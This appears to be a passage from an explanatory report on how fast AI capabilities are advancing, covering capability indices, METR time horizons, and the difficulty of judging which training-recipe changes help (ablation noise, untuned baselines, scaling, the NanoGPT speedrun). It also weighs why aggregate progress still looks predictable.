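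The September data make a lasting doubling of the pace look unlikely but can't rule out a moderate speed-up. At 20 points a year, for instance, the index would have risen 4.6 points since June. That is two points more than it actually rose, and one refit changed Mythos 5's score by nearly as much. In July Anthropic still called the picture "not conclusive", and its firmer wording in September is based on one additional model.

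Even if the line returns to its old slope, the jump may not be a one-time event. If Anthropic moves to a new class of model every 18 months and gains six points each time, these jumps alone add four points a year to the long-run trend. After a few years, a chart of the frontier might just show a steeper line. Earlier jumps of this kind may already be part of the old trend but hard to see because there are so few models.

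Progress at particular kinds of work can also speed up while a general index rises steadily. METR considered Mythos 5.1's results on the NanoGPT Speedrun consistent with above-trend progress in some abilities relevant to AI research, according to the same system card, but Anthropic found no further bend in its general index.

### The speed-up of 2024

Anthropic's line covers one company, so a jump in it could be a jump for the field or just one developer catching up. Epoch AI tracks the best ECI score from any developer. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data through December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

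A break in a fitted line can easily be a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a curve has to predict scores that it was not fitted to. Epoch applied it to four measures:

- the ECI itself
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks of different difficulty
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

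For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of models released up to a cut-off date. The simplest was a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch used each curve to predict the next six months of scores, recorded the error, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to fit noise should predict poorly, because the noise in the next six months will be different.

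The best curve across the first three measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others:

$$y = a_k + b_k t,\qquad k\in\{\text{reasoning},\ \text{non-reasoning}\}$$

Here $y$ is the score and $t$ is the time. The two lines can differ in height ($a_k$) and in slope ($b_k$). In Epoch's data, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The field therefore had both a one-off jump and faster improvement in 2024, whereas Anthropic claims only a jump for its own models in 2026.

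Frequent launches can make progress look faster, since a developer that releases every month sets more records than one that releases twice a year. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways. One was to draw straight lines between successive records and use a value for every day, which removes the advantage of frequent launches. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

The cause and exact shape of the acceleration are less certain. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers trained models to reason, put more reinforcement learning into post-training, and let models use more compute while answering. The term "reasoning model" covers all three changes. The date is also uncertain, since the April 2024 breakpoint in Epoch's earlier analysis falls five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. Several other curves that bend upwards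 predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

Epoch also already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point when it chose to separate them from other models, and testing on later scores doesn't fully correct for that. But this objection applies mainly to the two-line description, because several curves that don't use this split also did better than the single straight line on three of the four measures.

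On WeirdML V2, a straight line described progress best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, which would explain why progress did not speed up. Another plausible explanation is that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend might not have been visible.

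The three measures that did speed up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Developers targeted both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have accelerated as much. Lewis's objection that newer evaluations favour the skills of reasoning models supports this warning. It seems safe to say that models began to improve faster at checkable work around 2024, but it is much less clear whether they did so at everything else.

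The ECI shows no second acceleration of that size in 2026. Epoch puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for September 2024 to September 2026. If Mythos Preview was a large jump for Anthropic, it did not noticeably speed up progress across the whole field.

### Time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

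$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. The formula is almost the same as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of an estimated difficulty. This gives METR a natural unit, the doubling of task length, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

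In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The shorter doubling times suggest that progress sped up, and because the three periods overlap, the difference between early and late progress is larger than these figures show.

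In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the January rate. Later estimates of the doubling time are somewhat longer. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

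This measure ought to help with the question about Mythos Preview, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of evaluations. But to locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves, and its suite has few tasks long enough for Mythos Preview to usually fail. METR could say only that an early version of the model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

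The lower bound on Mythos Preview's horizon, at least 16 hours, is compatible with every account of the jump. METR's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, released in February, is about 12 hours. A model released two months later would have a horizon of about 17 hours if horizons doubled every four months, and about 19 hours if they doubled every 89 days. If Mythos Preview instead represents 8.6 months of progress in two, as the highest slope ratio implies, and horizons normally double every three months, its horizon would be about 87 hours, or more than two working weeks.

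### The rates side by side

| Measure | Models covered | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's best | 13.6 to 15.7 points a year, up to February 2026 | about 11 points a year, June to September 2026, after a jump of 5.8 points |
| ECI | best of any developer | about 8 points a year, up to April 2024 | 14 to 16 points a year since then, depending on the period |
| METR's 50% horizon | best of any developer | one doubling in 196 days, whole series since 2019 | one doubling in 89 days, from 2024 to January 2026 |
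| METR's 80% horizon | best of any developer | | one doubling in 4.2 months, as of May 2026 |

An AECI point may be larger or smaller than an ECI point, so the 5.8-point AECI jump can't simply be added to Epoch's chart. Both indices rise by around 15 points a year and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but one shared value doesn't give them the same unit.

Changes in pace are easier to compare than the rates themselves. The ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after its break as before. METR's horizon has grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole series, which includes the fast period. Both measures therefore roughly doubled their pace at about the same time. Anthropic's line doesn't provide a test of this finding, because most of it lies after the break.

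Epoch roughly equates five ECI points with one doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. This is closer to the estimates from May and June than to METR's 89 days. It is only a consistency check, because Epoch derived the conversion by comparing the two series.

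## Why is it hard to tell which change to the recipe helps?

Developers usually test a change to the recipe with an ablation on a small model, because they can't afford to train the full-sized model twice. The result applies to one small model with particular code, settings and random seed. But developers want to know whether the change will help a model that costs thousands of times as much and contains dozens of other changes.

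Suppose an engineer at Alder, an invented company, proposes a change to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. She trains one small model with the change and one without it, then tests both on the same 500 questions. The model with the change scores 61% and the other scores 60%.

### A gain of one point

This gain is almost worthless as evidence. If the questions are a random sample, a score of $p$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of

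$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 2.2 points for 60% on 500 questions. The gap between two independent scores has a standard error of 3.1 points. For a true gain of one point to equal two standard errors, each model would have to answer about 19,200 questions.

Alder can use fewer questions because both models answered the same ones. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. If $d$ is the share of questions that only one model gets right, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For two unrelated models that each score 60%, $d$ would be 48%, so the comparison would again need 19,200 questions. For two nearly identical models, $d$ might be only 10%, and about 4,000 questions would be enough. With 500 questions, the standard error is still 1.4 points, so the engineer can't tell her gain from luck.

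Longer tests don't remove the randomness in training itself. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the last 30 snapshots of models with a billion parameters. Scores on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points, although the snapshots were nearly the same model. Retraining with a different random seed can change scores as much. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of this size three times on each of 25 datasets, and for some datasets the standard deviation between runs was as high as two points on most tasks.

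Retraining a model many times to measure this noise is expensive, but Heineman and colleagues found a cheap substitute. They trained ten models with different starting parameters and ten with the data in different orders. The benchmarks on which these models disagreed most were largely the ones on which a single model's score jumped around between its last few snapshots. They therefore define a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio as

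$$\text{SNR}=\frac{(\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score})/\text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation over the last snapshots}/\text{mean score}}$$

A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio divides the differences in score between models trained with similar compute (the signal) by the variation in a single model's score during training (the noise). This ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in decision accuracy, which is how often results from small models correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. Neither the signal nor the noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

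Heineman and colleagues also tried to make benchmarks less noisy. Averaging scores from several late snapshots raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping questions can help too. Sixteen of MMLU's subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test and gave better decisions. Many of the noisiest subjects were known to contain faulty questions.

The biggest improvement came from replacing the percentage of correct answers with the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised small models' decision accuracy in picking the dataset for a larger model from 51%, about the level of chance, to 90%. Some of that gain may come from an easier target, because decision accuracy ranks the small and large models by the same measure, so changing the measure also changed the target. But when Magnusson and colleagues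 kept the large models' ordinary accuracy as the target, the probabilities small models gave to correct answers were still a good guide on several benchmarks.

However, a change that gives a lower loss than another can still do worse on benchmarks. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Sigmoid Attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks by 16 points, while AttnRes raised the loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points.

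Trying many changes also makes it likely that a useless one will appear to help. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, 19 useless changes have a 62% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Zhao and colleagues' baseline model varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so the best of 19 useless changes would typically look about 0.4 points better than the baseline. Six of their changes passed the usual threshold, but only two passed after they corrected for the number of tests: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which alters where the network rescales its internal values.

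If most changes are useless, many of those that pass even a decent test will be useless too. Suppose Alder tries 100 changes, ten of which help, and its test passes half of the good ones and 5% of the useless ones. It will adopt about five good changes and four or five useless ones, and it won't know which are which.

### A fair comparison

Alder's engineer can rule out luck by training each version several times, but she may still be comparing her change with a badly tuned baseline. This seems to have happened often with optimizers. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and many papers have reported that a replacement reaches the same loss with half the training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers had used an AdamW baseline with settings taken from GPT-3. Adjusting only the learning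 rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Someone could therefore report a twofold speed-up for an optimizer no better than AdamW.

Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer. Wen and colleagues tuned each of 11 optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

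The comparison also has to wait until the end of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as it falls. An engineer who stops both runs halfway to save money may pick the worse optimizer.

Careful benchmarks can still give opposite results. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon clearly beat another called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the opposite at about the same time. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other study used much smaller batches of text for each parameter update, which suits Mars. If they are right, both results could be correct for their own settings, and a developer would need to know which study is closer to its own training.

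By 2021, researchers had proposed many modifications to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. To find out why, Sharan Narang and colleagues implemented more than 40 modifications in the same code and trained models of roughly 220 million parameters with the same recipe (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). By Zhao and colleagues' count, about five modifications gave a meaningful improvement. Narang and colleagues suspected that many worked only in the setting where their inventors had tried them, or relied on details that other implementations lacked.

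Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models, and most of those modifications also failed. But a shared recipe has its own bias, because a modification may need different settings from the baseline. Shared code can also limit which version of a modification can be tested. Zhao and colleagues could add only a reduced version of HyperConnections to their code, so its poor performance is weak evidence against the full version.

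### From a small model to a larger one

If Alder's change passes all these tests, it still has to work in a larger model. *DataDecide* is the most direct test of how often that happens when the change is a new dataset. Magnusson and colleagues trained models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of their 25 datasets. They checked whether the datasets ranked in the same order at the small sizes as at the largest.

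Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were misranked. These mistakes probably matter less than their number suggests, since datasets that produce nearly equal models are the easiest to misrank. But the largest model was only about seven times the size of the small ones and took about 45 times as much compute. A frontier developer often has to extrapolate much further.

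How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, they could predict it with a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. On BoolQ, even runs close to the full size were barely useful for predicting it.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models for each dataset. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. A scaling law can forecast the result of a fixed recipe quite well, but choosing between two recipes is harder, because a forecast that is off by three points can't show which of two datasets is better when they differ by one point.

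The gain from a better optimizer tends to shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues measured an optimizer's speed by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times as fast at 300 and 520 million, and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. In the largest models, the advantage no longer showed up in benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. When they extended their fitted curves to 7 billion parameters, Muon was predicted to be slightly worse than AdamW.

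That last step is a forecast from small models, with the usual risks. It also assumes a modest amount of data for the model's size, and the speed-ups grew when Wen and colleagues trained on more data. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, used a variant of Muon despite the general preference for AdamW. There is good evidence that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but we can't infer from it that Muon is useless at the frontier.

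Zhao and colleagues took some of their modifications from 1.2 billion parameters to 3 billion. These are the gains over the baseline in average benchmark score:

| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters | Gain at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | 0.67 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ReLU² | 0.49 | 0.93 |
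| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU together | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention and QK-Norm together | 0.23 | 1.18 |

All the modifications that finished training at the larger size still helped, but their ranking was completely different. The best one at 3 billion parameters had looked indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller model is useful for finding out whether a change helps, but not for choosing between changes that help. They trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have inflated every gain in the last column. But the run would have to be very unlucky to account for all the gains, because the smallest is more than four times the variation they saw between baseline runs at the smaller size.

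HybridNorm failed more severely. It was one of the two modifications with strong statistical support in the smaller model, but in the larger one the calculations broke down and training stopped. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the run with two other seeds, it failed at about the same point. They attribute this to a known weakness of the design, which amplifies variation in the network's internal values from layer to layer. The smaller model, with 24 layers, stayed just within the limit, but the larger one, with 28, exceeded it. Alder's engineer could not have predicted this from the smaller model's benchmark scores.

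### Changes that don't add up

By this stage Alder has other changes waiting too, each with a promising ablation. Combining them will often save less compute than the separate results suggest, because two changes may fix the same problem. If four changes each save 20%, training would take 41% of the original compute only if the savings multiplied in full.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how large this effect can be. They removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and recorded how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The product of these separate compute multipliers was 21.7, but when they changed everything together, the combined multiplier was only 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, where independent multipliers would add, the combined gain was about a third smaller than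 expected.

Zhao and colleagues' results at 1.2 billion parameters look similar. QK-Norm alone gained 0.53 points and Selective Attention alone gained 0.45, but the two together gained only 0.23. This could easily be noise, since a single run varies by about 0.2 points. Interactions are harder to measure than single changes because the engineer needs four versions of the model: one with neither change, one with each, and one with both. The interaction is

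$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

where $S$ is the score of each version. If every score has a standard error of 0.21 points, the interaction has one of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for a single change. To measure the interaction as precisely, Alder must train each version twice as many times, and there are twice as many versions.

A developer can't test every combination of changes, because twenty proposed changes form 190 pairs and more than a million possible recipes. It has to add changes in groups, without knowing how much each one contributes. If the new recipe is worse than expected, engineers can remove changes one at a time to find the cause, but two of the changes may be harmful only together.

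Some changes help mainly by making other changes possible. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements, such as better learning schedules, saved little compute but made training more stable. Greater stability may allow a higher learning rate or a deeper network. An ablation that holds all other settings fixed does not measure this benefit, but if the engineers retune those settings, they are no longer testing one change.

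### The final run

The final run differs from the ablations in more than size. OpenAI staff discussed such differences in April 2025, in a recorded conversation about pretraining GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained the model on the "precisely same stack" as GPT-4. By "stack" he meant the layers of systems that run the training, and one change was in how those systems managed the run's state. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team had to rethink almost every stage, from coordinating the computers to handling the data and evaluating the model.

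This makes it hard to trace the result to any one decision. When a model of this size does better or worse than expected, the cause may be a new idea in the recipe, a change to the data, a fault in software that nobody had needed before, or some combination of these. A fault can also make a good idea look bad. For example, if a new way of distributing the work introduces small numerical errors, engineers may blame the architecture they introduced at the same time.

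The developer also never trains the final model a second time without Alder's attention change, so it can't know how much the change contributed. Magnusson and colleagues point out that methods for choosing data had usually not been tested with such a comparison. People used a method to choose a dataset, trained one large model on it and took the model's good performance as evidence that the method worked, although the rejected dataset might have produced a better model.

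A change that doesn't help can stay in a recipe for years because the models trained with it are good, as the wrong balance of model size and data did before Chinchilla. Removing it feels risky, and even if a small ablation finds no benefit, the change might still help a large model.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Companies rarely publish a list of the changes they made to a model and the gain from each. The closest public equivalent is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest started by Keller Jordan. Contestants train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. Because the target and the machine stay fixed, contestants can measure the effect of a change in seconds of training time. They can also repeat a run many times.

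The first entry in the record history, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, took 45 minutes in May 2024. By June 2026, a new record had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post relayed in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). That is about 35 times as fast as the first.

Most of the individual steps were small, at least in the stretch that *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers. It lists 16 changes with a rough estimate of the time each saved:

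| Kind of change | Number | Estimated total saving | Largest single saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 10 | 19 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Engineering | 6 | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |

The machine-learning changes include varying how far back the model can look during training, using batches of different sizes, and deleting part of the network's first layer. The engineering changes make the same calculations run faster without necessarily reducing the number of operations, so they wouldn't all count as compute multipliers. The total alone doesn't show that about a third of the estimated saving came from engineering.

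Each contestant starts from the previous record, so a two-second saving measures a change's effect given everything already in the code. The same idea might have saved ten seconds a year earlier or nothing a year later, so the log only partly resembles a set of ablations. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) preserves this order by turning 19 successive records into tasks for AI agents, each starting with the previous record's code.

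The record history also leaves out the failures, which matter more for judging how predictable the successes were. Prime Intellect, a company that let AI agents work on the speedrun, provides some evidence on these failures in its released logs of about 10,000 runs. The company reports that the agents were good at trying out settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. This kind of search can make progress without anyone predicting which attempt will work, if each attempt takes little compute.

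Success in the speedrun is weak evidence about larger models, however. Jordan and his collaborators developed Muon, the optimizer whose advantage Wen and colleagues found to shrink as models get larger. The speedrun's model is almost exactly the size of the smallest one in Wen and colleagues' study, and Muon and similar optimizers did best at that size.

### Looking back over eleven years

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the progress of language models from 2012 to 2023 in hindsight, after the field had settled on the changes that work. They started from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who had compared hundreds of published models and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

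The ablations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute, and many saved almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested. These were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them raises the total to a factor of about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

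They think that most of the missing gain depends on scale. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of language model before the transformer, at a range of small sizes. For each kind they fitted a power law in compute to the reducible loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improved faster as compute grew. The factor by which an LSTM needs more compute to match a transformer then grows as

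$$C^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C^{\,0.39}$$

where $C$ is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from about 8 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, it reaches 352.

Moving to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7 at that scale, calculated from published scaling laws. The many smaller improvements contribute 2.6 after allowing for their interactions. Multiplying all the factors together gives about 3,360. In logarithmic terms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to data, tokenizers, smaller innovations they didn't study, or errors in their exponents.

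Those errors could be large. Their biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, so they were extending the curves over several orders of magnitude of compute. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned, like the old AdamW baselines. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have done the same for LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap between the two.

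The experiments show fairly clearly that the transformer's advantage grows over the range tested, and in most of the variations Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively established that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, but the extrapolation is too sensitive to support that much certainty.

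If they are right, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the point of comparison. A series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, even if nobody invents anything new. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models stay about twice as efficient.

Small ablations may therefore understate the benefit of a new architecture, whereas Wen and colleagues found that they can overstate the benefit of a new optimizer. If one extends Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves downwards, they cross at around $10^{13}$ FLOP, below which the LSTM would perform better. That is far outside the range they tested, but a developer that rejects every change without an early gain could plausibly miss the next improvement of this kind. It can reduce this risk by testing some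 unpromising changes at larger sizes, but it can run only a few such tests and has little basis for choosing them.

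## How can the total be predictable when the parts are not?

Developers often can't tell which change to the recipe will help, yet the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Gains from many small changes average out.
- Compute, staff and spending grow steadily, so progress does too.
- New methods arrive as old ones run down.
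- Companies aim for a certain pace and hold back models that fall short of it.
- The usual ways of measuring progress hide much of its unevenness.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they differ on what would end the trend. In his 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez called extending a line one of the most reliable ways to forecast, as long as the forecaster also has some intuition for what would stop the trend.

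### Many small gains

Suppose Alder, the invented company, tries 100 changes for its next model. Each has a 20% chance of giving a compute multiplier of 1.10 and otherwise does nothing. (These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real developer.) About 20 of the changes should work, so the typical total is

$$1.10^{20}\approx 6.7$$

If the outcomes are independent, the number of successes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times 0.2\times 0.8}=4$. Within one standard deviation of the expected 20 successes, the total gain ranges from 4.6× (16 successes) to 9.8× (24 successes). On a logarithmic scale, Alder can forecast its total gain to within about a fifth, even though any single change will probably fail.

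This depends heavily on the outcomes being independent. If each pair of them has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of successes $K$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(K)=np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of changes and $p$ is the chance that each one works. A correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large. The total is then about as uncertain as if Alder had tried ten big independent changes instead of 100 small ones:

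| Candidate changes, each with a 20% chance | Typical total | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes worth 1.10×, independent | 6.7× | 4.6× to 9.8× |
| 100 changes worth 1.10×, correlated at 0.1 | 6.7× | 1.9× to 24× |
| 10 changes worth 2.6×, independent | 6.7× | 2.0× to 22× |

Some correlation is likely. Alder's engineers probably tested all 100 changes on the same small model, and if that model misleads them about one change, it may mislead them about similar ones. A software fault in the final run could also spoil many good changes at once.

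Averaging also works badly if a few changes matter much more than the rest. One 5× breakthrough would equal 84% of Alder's typical gain for a whole generation. Real compute multipliers seem to vary this much. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that every frontier company frequently finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. He guesses that the total gain is about 4× a year. At that rate, a single 10× find would equal about 20 months of progress, and small finds alone would have to come seven or eight times a year. His guess comes from an essay arguing that a Chinese competitor's cheap model was unexceptional, which is easier to argue if the usual trend is fast.

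The best public evidence for averaging is the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast, so the average record gained less than 5%. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as lowering a setting or switching to a newly released library, account for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the speed-up came from using fewer operations rather than using the chips better, so most of it would count as compute multipliers.

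No single step dominated the total, even among the large early ones. The first ten records listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8 in nine steps. This is a factor of 5.8, close to Alder's typical gain. The largest step was a bundle of architectural changes worth 1.47×, or about 22% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

However, the speedrun record did not improve steadily over calendar time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then dropped by another 20% in three months. Averaging can make the gain from 100 attempts predictable, but a predictable gain per year also requires that attempts keep coming at a steady rate and stay about as fruitful as the earlier ones. A contest among volunteers guarantees neither. The record history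 also omits failures, so nobody knows whether the contestants' success rate was close to 20%.

Averaging over many small changes would be a poor explanation for the predictable total if a few changes supplied most of the gain, and from 2012 to 2023 they may have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers alone accounts for 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress was more "punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest. Their estimate relies on a long extrapolation from small models, but the true share would have to be far lower for averaging to explain those years.

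Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han looked at a later period in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They picked one public dataset and one published model design for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. Over those years, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Progress in both was uneven. For example, a dataset called the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because its patents and legal opinions help little with general multiple-choice questions.

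Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings overlap a good deal. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 44, whereas the 2025 data and design together saved only about 1.57× a year, or a factor of 15 over six years. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain is nearly a third smaller than expected, about the same shortfall as Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablations. Overlap like this lowers the total but doesn't necessarily make it less predictable, because the trend will still be straight if every generation loses about a third of its apparent gain.

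### Steady growth in inputs

A company's yearly progress depends on how many ideas it can try and how much compute it can devote to the ones that work. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has been growing by 49% a year. These two rates multiply to about 5.2, which roughly matches the growth in compute, although they cover different periods.

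Compute has grown more regularly than some of the factors that drive it. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When performance per dollar barely improves, a company can compensate by buying more chips or training for longer. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, so companies decide much of their future compute long before they know which research ideas will work.

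Other inputs have grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grows 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, headcount grows 2.4× a year at Anthropic, 2× at OpenAI and 1.4× at Google DeepMind. The staff figures are rough, since recent figures for OpenAI's headcount from market research firms and press reports differ by a factor of about two.

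Suppose a capability index rises by $k$ points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the savings from better software (algorithms and data). If compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year and software improves by a factor of $s$, the index rises each year by

$$k\,(\log_{10} g+\log_{10} s)$$

This is a straight line when both factors stay constant. Compute's share of the slope depends on $s$, which is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that $s$ is around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If $g$ is 5, compute accounts for 41% of the slope when $s$ is 10, 70% when $s$ is 2 and 29% when $s$ is 50.

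Growth in compute may also explain why software progress looks so regular, because the transformer's advantage over older models grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1× a year, and suggest that this steady growth may have driven measured algorithmic progress more than steady discoveries did. But compute couldn't have kept growing without research. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, since gradients explode, memory runs out and training slows sharply as models and clusters get bigger.

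None of this explains why more compute should improve a model smoothly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dario Amodei*, Amodei offers a guess that he calls pure speculation. He suggests that language has a few very common patterns, such as basic sentence structure, and a long tail of rarer, more complex ones. Larger networks would capture more of the tail, so if the tail is smooth, the improvement would be too.

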